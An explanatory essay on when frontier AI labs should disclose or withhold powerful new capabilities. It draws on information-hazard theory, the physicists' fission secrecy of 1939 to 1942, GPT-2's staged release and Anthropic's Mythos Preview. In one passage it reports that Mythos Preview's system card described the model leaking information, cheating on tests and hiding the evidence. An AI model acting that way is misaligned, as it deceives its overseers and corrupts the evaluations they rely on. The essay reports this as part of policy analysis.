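# When AI companies hold back news of powerful new capabilities: the case for silence, the case for disclosure, and what staff may say

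## What can be held back, and from whom

Frontier labs are the companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab usually has a working version of a model well before releasing it to people outside the company. In the meantime, its staff test the model and often use it in their work. They may learn that it can do something important that nobody outside knows about, such as find security flaws in software that banks depend on or prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The company then has to decide whether to say anything and, if so, what, to whom and when.

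It is hard for outsiders to establish how much the labs are holding back at any moment. In late November 2026 the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that sources described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the two companies had released. The sources were anonymous, and readers cannot measure the gap themselves.

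### Internal deployment and system cards

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or do AI research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and they expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively" because they also want to count models that a lab both sells and uses internally to generate training data or evaluate other models. The two definitions largely agree on unreleased models, which matter most for news that a company is holding back.

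A system card is the document in which a lab reports a model's test results and safeguards. Labs can be frank in these cards. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, the company reported that the model could leak information, cheat on tests and hide the evidence, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released*. But labs usually publish a card when they release a model, and Charnock and colleagues point out that internal work unconnected with that release may then go unreported. A risk report, which a lab publishes periodically, can fill some of the gap. Anthropic used one to describe "Model 2", which its staff use heavily and which it has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

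### Five things a lab can keep to itself

A lab that keeps quiet about a new capability may be withholding any of five things, and it can disclose one without disclosing the others.

The most basic information a company can hold back is that a capability exists, which takes only one sentence to disclose. A capability is something people can demonstrate a model doing, whether or not anyone outside the company can use the model.

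A result is something obtained with the capability, such as a proof, a list of software flaws or a design for a molecule. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported a result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The company said an unreleased research version of its model Claude had raised a proven lower bound on the share of a certain function's zeros that obey the hypothesis, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Mathematicians could check the proof but not use the model. By contrast, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced what Mythos Preview could do but withheld nearly all the software flaws it had found, because more than 99% of them were still unpatched.

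A company may also keep a model's existence secret, though such secrets often leak. Mythos became known through apparent leaks before Anthropic announced it. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing only an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model.

A lab can keep a model for its own staff, share it with a few chosen organisations, sell it with some functions blocked, or open it to everyone. In a staged release, the lab extends access in steps, to more users or to stronger versions.

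A lab can also hold back its method, meaning how it trained the model or which tools, instructions and amounts of computing power produced the result. Details of method can fall under either of the two grounds Anthropic gave for blacking out passages in a published risk report: that the text would increase the risk of misuse, or that it was commercially sensitive and the public would gain too little from reading it.

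A company can disclose that it has a finding on file without revealing what the finding is. Anthropic (2026) lists 7,349 entries on its public dashboard of software flaws, each a "hash", a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the document, and the slightest change to the document gives a different string. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the text is the one it originally recorded. The hash does not show whether the finding is correct, and the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records.

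### Six audiences

The public is the widest audience, and anything announced to it also reaches rivals and criminals. A company can tell the other five audiences in confidence.

Regulators can receive details that a company would not publish. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues note. Outside evaluators can test a model themselves instead of relying on the lab's account. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let one such evaluator, the independent research organisation METR, examine the strongest models they were using internally. Charnock and colleagues describe this joint assessment as the first of its kind across companies. They concede that it is hard to confirm a report beyond what the developer chooses to disclose without that sort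 of access.

A lab can also warn some of the people a capability endangers and not others. A hacking capability endangers the maker of the vulnerable software, the firms that run it and those firms' customers. The companies that received early access to Mythos Preview worked at first under confidentiality agreements. According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman said that the partners had asked for these agreements and that Anthropic had since adapted them so that important information could be shared more widely.

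Investors want to know anything that may change a company's value, but they may buy shares before it is announced. Late on a Sunday night in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he messaged the chief executive to ask about his "ability to announce". According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he announced it that Friday, one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The first buyers therefore bought their shares before the claim was public.

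A lab's own staff are also an audience, and usually more than one. The people who run the tests know first. Anthropic let its technical employees, but not the rest of its staff, read the passages it had blacked out of the public risk report. Unlike the other audiences, employees can pass on what they know, with or without permission.

### Silence, denial, hint and misleading statement

Suppose a reporter asks a lab whether any of its models can break into a bank, and the lab has such a model but has not announced it. The lab can decline to answer, which is silence. Saying "We do not comment on unreleased models" is also silence, provided the lab says it every time, whether or not it has something to hide. The lab can answer "no", which is a denial and in this case a lie. A staff member can give a hint by remarking that people who defend networks have a hard year ahead, which suggests that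 something exists without stating anything an outsider could check. Or the lab can make a misleading statement, such as that none of the models it sells can do this, which is true but leaves the reporter believing the lab has no such model.

Real statements are often harder to sort. Mills reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads the work of making models behave as their developers intend, posted that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The post quoted an essay by the company's chief executive about the pace of the whole industry. Some readers probably took the post as a hint about a particular model and others as a general opinion, and either reading fits the words. When Axios asked Anthropic about its unreleased models, a spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which neither confirmed nor denied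 any particular capability.

Incomplete answers are a further difficulty because an inattentive reader could easily miss what they leave out. After Anthropic replied in August 2026 to Congressman Casar's questions about security incidents, he wrote back with a list of what the company had not answered fully. He asked, for instance, which period and which models its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether it could now affirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones.

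Silence by itself usually doesn't change what people believe, but it misleads them when the company has given them reason to expect news. For example, a lab may have promised to report every dangerous capability, or it may know that officials treat its latest system card as current when the card describes a much weaker model. In either case, saying nothing leaves people believing something false.

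### Why early findings are uncertain

When a lab first makes a discovery, it rarely knows exactly what it has found, so it can often honestly say only that the finding is "potentially significant."

One reason is that a test can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one once models complete nearly every task in it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic faced this problem when judging whether its model Opus 4.6 could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer useful, so it based its judgement primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In August 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessments for the same reason. OpenAI, meanwhile, was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities,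 an uncertainty that reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities.

Some findings also turn out to be wrong when checked. According to the dashboard, Anthropic's models had identified 37,966 candidate software flaws by 2 November 2026, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), so about one in seventeen of those reviewed was wrong. Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for review first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. "Confirmed" also includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the software's maintainers see no need to fix. To break into a system, an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working method of attack and get past any other defences.

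Even in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, it takes time to be certain of a result. Alpöge published his argument as 17 million lines of code that a computer could check. Hours later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved.

### The banking case

An invented example makes the choices easier to compare. On day 0, a frontier lab's security team asks an unreleased model to break into a copy of software that many banks use, running on machines cut off from the internet. The model succeeds in three out of ten attempts. Other staff already use the same model to write code. The team does not know whether the attack would work against a real bank, whether the vendor that makes the software already knows about the flaws, or whether a rival's model or a criminal group could do the same. By day 7,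 a human researcher has reproduced the break-in and traced it to two flaws. The vendor has repaired one by day 30 and both by day 90, when some banks have still not installed the repairs.

Security researchers already work to dates like these. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Since July 2025, it has also published a bare notice within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists little more than the vendor (Apple), the product (macOS Frameworks), the date of the report (30 October 2026) and the deadline (28 January 2027).

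The AI companies' own policies differ. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the earlier 90-day period with shorter ones for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or as soon as a repair is out, and after 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. OpenAI tells the vendor privately first and leaves the timing open by default. Depending on which policy applied, the public might first hear of the two banking flaws on day 7, day 30 or day 90, or at no fixed time.

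The lab could say the following, and in every instance it could also say nothing.

| Audience | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | That security tests of a new model are under way | The vendor's name, the product and a deadline, without details | That an unreleased model can find serious flaws in financial software | The details of both flaws, and the test results |
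| Regulators | An early warning, marked as unconfirmed | The confirmed finding, and who inside the lab can use the model | The state of the repairs, and the new limits on the model | A full written assessment |
| Outside evaluators | A request to repeat the test | Access to the model and the test set-up | The lab's reply to their results | Permission to publish their conclusions |
| People endangered | To the vendor: a report is on its way | To the vendor: both flaws in full, with suggested repairs | To the banks: how to protect themselves until the second repair arrives | To the banks: install both repairs now; to customers: what the risk was |
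| Investors | That models in testing may carry security risks | That a security finding is under review | That the finding may delay a release | The expected delay and cost |
| Staff | To the testers and the security team: everything | To all users of the model: new rules for its use | To everyone: the finding, and what they may say about it | What is now public and what is still confidential |

Publication does not always keep to the timetable. VulnCheck, a security firm, once counted ten findings on Anthropic's list that had passed the 90-day deadline without being published. Repairs are slow as well. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by 2 November 2026, it knew that maintainers had patched 629, although some of the reports were only days old. Other companies may then have to add a patch to their own products before it reaches users, a delay Willis calls the "upstream patch gap".

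All these policies deal with software flaws, which a vendor can repair, but the model can still be used to look for more in the same package or in others. By day 90, the lab may have told the vendor everything about both flaws without mentioning that it has an unreleased model or how well that model performs. Under Anthropic's policy, the vendor would also learn that AI found the flaws, because the company labels reports of discoveries made by a model.

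## How an announcement can itself do harm

If the lab in the banking example told nobody about the break-in, the banks would stay exposed for longer. But a public statement could also hurt them, even if it were entirely true and gave no technical details. The argument for waiting has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Spreading true information can cause harm.
2. When people learn that something is possible, they know where to look and have more reason to try.
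3. If a company delays an announcement, it gains time to check the finding, and the people in danger gain time to prepare.
4. So a company is sometimes right to delay.

Delay also causes harm, so the conclusion follows only with the further assumption that in some cases a delay prevents more harm than it causes. Most of the disagreement is about which cases those are.

### Four kinds of information hazard

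*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information, such as a lab overstating a finding and frightening customers into emptying their accounts. Four of the kinds of hazard it describes matter for an AI company.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the banking case, the details would be a full description of the two flaws or a working program that exploits them.

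An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk when it spreads, even without details. In Bostrom's example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The equivalent here is the news, without any technical details, that a general-purpose AI model can break into banking software.

Information can also be dangerous when it is already public. An adversary has to work out which of many ways to do harm are worth pursuing, so anyone who points to a promising one creates an attention hazard. Criminals may already know that many banks use the same software package but never have thought of attacking it, and a statement naming the package could give them the idea. Even the bare notices from Google's Project Zero carry a little of this risk, since they name a vendor and a product.

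A signalling hazard is the harm that can come from what people infer about a speaker. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks to protect their own reputations, leaving important questions unstudied. A lab's researchers could similarly hesitate to warn the public about bank security if they expect people to take the warning for an advertisement. An announcement also reveals roughly how advanced the lab's unreleased model is, which may interest potential thieves.

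Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. His examples establish the first premise, though they don't show that any particular announcement is too dangerous to make. A lab that calls its finding an information hazard still has to explain who would use the information and how.

### What others gain from knowing "it can be done"

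The second premise rests mainly on idea hazards. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can make someone else more likely to succeed in replicating it.

One reason is financial. Suppose a rival is considering a project that would cost $100 million and earn $300 million if it worked, and puts the chance of success at 20%. The expected return is $60 million, so the rival doesn't start. Then another company announces that it has succeeded at the same project, and the rival raises its estimate to 80%. The expected return is now $240 million and the project looks worthwhile, although the rival has learned nothing about the method. If the rival had put the chance at 60% to begin with, it would have started without the announcement.

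The news also helps a team that has already started. After ten failed attempts, researchers often can't tell whether they are using the wrong approach or trying to do something impossible. Knowing that somebody has succeeded gives them a reason to keep trying. If they also learn from the announcement that a general-purpose model did the work, they can stop building a specialised one.

Knowing that something is possible helps much less when the hard part is getting the materials, money or skilled people. News of Hiroshima spurred the Soviet atomic project but did not remove such obstacles. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), estimated that the project employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made the bomb his highest priority, partly because it had been shown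 to work and partly to deprive the United States of any diplomatic advantage from having it. By 1951 over 600,000 people were working on the project in one way or another. Yet even with an American design obtained by spies, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, about two years later than its scientists had first planned. It had to find uranium and build reactors, and knowing that the bomb worked didn't help with either.

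For news to do harm, people must also believe it. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed Moscow a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Moscow did nothing. The German army was advancing on the city, and according to Holloway the head of the secret police apparently suspected a trap. The physicist Igor Kurchatov read the report in late 1942 and judged the bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

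A public announcement by a major lab is easier to believe than a leaked document, especially if it comes with a result outsiders can check. But its effect depends on what people already know. Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, rival labs have had little reason to doubt that a model can find serious software flaws. If the lab in the banking example now made a similar statement without details, rivals would probably learn much less from it than they did from the first announcement.

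### The physicists' secret, 1939–42

Physicists faced the same choice shortly before the Second World War. A particle called a neutron can split an atom's nucleus, a process called fission. If each split releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split further atoms in a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

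Szilard learned of the discovery of fission in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

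On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, Szilard was more tentative in the letter, writing that it might be necessary to prevent publication and that he would cable if the physicists in New York agreed on any steps. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

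The Columbia group had found the same thing independently and had sent its papers to *Physical Review*. After a long argument, Fermi agreed to ask the editor to hold them. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled a detailed scheme to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to record who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr of Denmark went along despite doubting that anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

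Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart, who had access to the physicists' papers and to interviews with them, found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He thought his group might have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power if others published first. He also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. In his reply he cited an American press report about an experiment in Washington, although that experiment concerned a different, harmless effect.

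On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. The paper contained no bomb design, but it convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments as a direct result, and Weart credits the paper with setting off government-supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This is probably the best historical evidence for the second premise. It also supports part of the third, since a group that had taken longer to check its measurements might have published a less alarming number.

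The physicists were better at keeping secrets in 1940. Szilard held back his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work, and Louis Turner of Princeton delayed one that contained, without his realising it, the easiest route to a bomb. After Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would suit a reactor, a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and abandoned carbon for a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

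In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step of Turner's route. Other scientists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee approved the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited group. Breit expected the sensitive papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, and the government took no part. The controls also applied to later discoveries. According to a review in the journal Inference, the team that discovered plutonium in December 1940 withheld the details until after the war.

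Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. His paper appeared in *Physical Review* in 1940 and was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, according to JF Ptak Science Books. In 1942 he looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded from this that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

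The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, though popular versions of this story often credit it with launching the Soviet project. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports, and Holloway says that information about German work had reached Stalin by the time he ordered a feasibility study in September 1942. Flerov's inference was correct, but it may not have made much difference. The physicists could have made that inference harder by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission. A lab that always declines to comment on unreleased models follows the same principle, because its refusal doesn't reveal whether it has something to hide.

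Ord (2022) warns against assuming that other technologies will follow the history of the bomb, though he thinks that history offers valuable hints. One difference is that American physicists in 1940 were preparing to face a common enemy and sent nearly all their important papers to one journal, whose editor could hold them back. AI labs are commercial rivals, and each can announce whatever it likes on its own website.

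### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The physicists' silence was useful because almost nothing they could have published would have protected a city from an atomic bomb. Other kinds of knowledge are more useful for defence. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how costly it would be to put in place everywhere.

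According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what a company reveals. Almost anyone can use a ready-made attack program, so publishing one would mostly help unskilled criminals. Merely announcing that a model can break into a bank would help them little, since they can't train such a model. The announcement would most help a government or rival lab that could almost build one but had not thought it worth the money.

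Disclosure is usually the better choice for software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so silence protects less. In biology, a published method for making a dangerous virus may help attackers immediately, while defenders may be unable to develop a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV still has none. They accept that publication may be worthwhile where scientists could produce an effective treatment in reasonable time, so the case for publishing can differ from one pathogen to the next.

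Flaws in physical security, like those in biology, can be harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is similarly hard to fix. Criminals had recently used an AI-generated imitation of a chief executive's voice to obtain money over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Programs that detect AI-generated material may help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

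Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, including scientific progress and outside scrutiny of the labs, and say that these may outweigh the harm. They also wrote before AI models could find thousands of software flaws. Patching one flaw may be quick, but by November 2026 Anthropic knew of repairs for only a small share of the flaws it had reported. A backlog like that reduces the advantage that made openness attractive for software, and the news that a model can find such flaws stays dangerous for longer.

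### How much time a delay gives defenders

The third premise depends on what people do during the delay. Suppose the vendor and the banks need 90 days to secure their systems after they hear of the flaws, and criminals need 20 days to find the flaws after a public announcement. Without an announcement, criminals will find them on their own, either on day 120 or on day 40. We can use these invented numbers to compare how many days the banks would be open to attack under three policies.

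| What the lab does | Criminals would find the flaws alone on day 120 | Criminals would find them alone on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Announces publicly on day 0 | 70 days | 70 days |
| Tells nobody until day 60, then announces | 70 days | 110 days |
| Tells the vendor and banks on day 0, announces on day 90 | 0 days | 50 days |

In the first column, silence towards everyone doesn't help, because defenders and criminals both start 60 days later. In the second column, it makes matters worse. Only a private warning gives defenders time to act before attackers have the capability.

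The table assumes that the repairs take 90 days however many people help. If a public announcement brought in enough volunteers to cut that to 50 days, the banks would be exposed for 30 days. Announcing would then be better than a private warning if criminals would otherwise have found the flaws on day 40, but worse if they would have needed until day 120. To choose between the two, a lab has to estimate how soon others will make the same discovery, which is usually the number it knows least about.

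Researchers often publish at once because someone else may soon make the same discovery. This is a serious argument, since groups in Paris and New York found the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, and OpenAI was reportedly close behind Anthropic with a model like Mythos Preview. But researchers can overestimate their competition. Fermi and the French group both believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found that theirs were the only two groups doing that sort of experiment. If the two groups had agreed to wait, they might have gained months.

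Shevlane and Dafoe go further and argue that researchers should disregard the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The question is useful for setting a common rule, because otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. The reasoning is less convincing for a single lab when no rule exists, because if a rival is going to announce next week, one more week of silence will protect hardly anyone.

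### Leaks

A company may also fail to keep its secret. The Soviet Union obtained the British report of 1941 and later the design of the American plutonium bomb. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster as the technological gap between two sides grows. If so, a lab far ahead of its rivals should expect to keep its findings secret only briefly. Clumsy concealment can make things worse, because an adversary who discovers it may infer that the secret is valuable.

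Still, a leak rarely reaches everyone. Germany never received the British report, and its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was at first sceptical when he heard the news of Hiroshima. Leaks therefore make secrecy less reliable against a capable foreign intelligence service than against ordinary criminals. For the company, the risk of leaks is mainly a reason to prepare early. If the lab in the banking example has already warned the vendor and drafted a public statement, a leak on day 20 shortens the head start, but the banks don't have to learn of the danger from a newspaper.

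### Defenders who don't know

Silence also keeps information from people who could use it well. The Americans withheld their measurement of carbon, which left the German scientists' mistake uncorrected but also left British scientists thinking carbon was an unlikely choice for a reactor. Britain was at war with Germany and would have welcomed the information.

A company can reply that it could tell only selected people. Szilard's scheme and Breit's committee both provided for sharing papers with selected scientists, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software. But choosing whom to include is difficult. The lab may know which vendor makes the banking package but not which small banks run it, and those banks may have nobody who could act on a confidential warning. Some dangers, such as imitated voices,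 have no technical repair, and everyone who answers a telephone needs to guard against them. A private warning can't reach all those people, so the case for a prompt public warning is much stronger.

### A company judging its own case

Even if delay is sometimes right, the company deciding has its own interests. It may protect a commercial lead or avoid awkward questions by keeping quiet, or attract customers and investors by announcing. Either way it can give safety as its reason. Outsiders who haven't seen the evidence can't tell whether it is sincere, and the company may not be sure itself. Joliot objected to secrecy partly on principle, but his group also needed to publish first to raise money.

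The physicists found partial remedies. Breit's committee moved the decision from the authors to their colleagues, and the original dates on the papers protected the authors' claims to have been first. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. A lab could let outside experts see the evidence and decide how long it should wait. It could also record a hash of the finding, as Anthropic does for software flaws, to prove later what it knew. And it could set a publication date and have to justify every extension to someone.

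## Announcing a model without releasing it

A lab can tell the public what a new model does and still refuse to let most people use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had much better evidence of danger, and it gave the model to people who could repair some of the flaws the model found.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a program that continued text by predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages. Given an invented headline, it could write a plausible news story with made-up quotations and statistics. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, published a paper about it and released the smallest of four versions. The company withheld the largest version and the training text, though it let a few news organisations try the model.

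OpenAI said it was worried about malicious use. People could use GPT-2 to write fake news, or spam that filters would miss because every message was new. The company demonstrated a variant that produced endless favourable or hostile product reviews. Some researchers shared the concern, including Jeremy Howard, who warned that such programs could fill Twitter, email and the web with reasonable-sounding prose that drowned out everyone else.

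Others thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, saw no evidence that GPT-2 could do what the company feared and called its decision the "opposite of open". An open letter in The Gradient, an online magazine, compared the model to Photoshop, which it said had done society little harm because everyone knew about it. This was an argument for release, but it also gives some support to announcing a withheld model, since people don't need access to a model to learn that it can write convincing fakes.

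In May OpenAI switched to a staged release of increasingly large versions. It released one about half the size of the full model on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. By then other people had built their own, including OpenGPT-2, a free replica that appeared in August and was made from OpenAI's published descriptions for about $50,000 in computing. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who said in 2019 that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, although it might set a precedent.

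In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company may still have been right to wait, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had released everything in February. But the replica had been available for more than two months without causing the flood of fake text that people feared, so the delay probably prevented little harm. It could not have lasted much longer anyway, because OpenAI had published most of what a competent team needed to copy the model.

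Labs mostly stopped withholding finished models after that. According to The Decoder, they instead tested models before release, added safeguards and then sold access. Jack Clark, who had publicly handled the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic.

### How Mythos Preview became public

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model.

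The public learned of Anthropic's new model by accident, because the company had left draft blog posts in a data store that anyone could search. One draft named the model and described its cybersecurity risks as unprecedented, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic was testing its most capable model yet with a few customers. The company confirmed that the model existed but played down the leak, telling Fortune that the files were early drafts and contained no customer data.

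The drafts are evidence of what Anthropic intended before the public knew about the model. In them, Anthropic already planned to widen access gradually. It also described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", as The Decoder reported, and said it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release. So the company had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to go slowly.

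Three days after the leak, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The report made the warning public, but Anthropic had still not said what the model had found, so a criminal reading the news knew about as much as a hospital's security manager did.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company had no plans to make the model generally available. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to look for flaws in their own and other people's software. More than 40 others that build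 or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios why the company spoke publicly. He expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months and said the security industry needed to know what might be coming. After the leak, Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent, but it could have said much less than it did in its 244-page system card.

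### What happened after the announcement

Hours later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in financial executives to warn them about the model. The Bank of Canada summoned large lenders the next day. Officials in India, Japan and Australia also met with banks. Several big American banks began testing Mythos Preview at the urging of Bessent and Powell.

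A private warning to the software vendors would not have had this effect. A central bank knows which small banks are in danger, while a lab may not. But learning of the danger didn't give a bank the means to look for its own flaws. Some European banks had no access to the model, and the French company Mistral began developing its own in response.

Government agencies also had uneven access. Anthropic said on launch day that it had been briefing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber defence agency, which helps protect power plants, banks and other infrastructure. Two weeks later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that CISA still couldn't use the model, although some other government agencies could. Private companies therefore had a tool that CISA lacked. Anthropic had chosen those companies itself, without needing approval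 from any outside body.

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord reportedly got into the model, using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies workers to train AI models. The news came out two weeks later. Withholding the model still kept it from nearly everyone who might misuse it. But would-be intruders had learned from the public announcement that the model was worth stealing, and a lab that makes such an announcement has to secure its partners' access as well as its own computers.

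Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the process as public-spirited, citing the detailed system card, the government briefings and the work with companies on repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the process to about 150 more organisations in June.

On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models, and that it expected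 to release one once it had built better safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from the dates whether the company finished that work quickly or lowered its standard.

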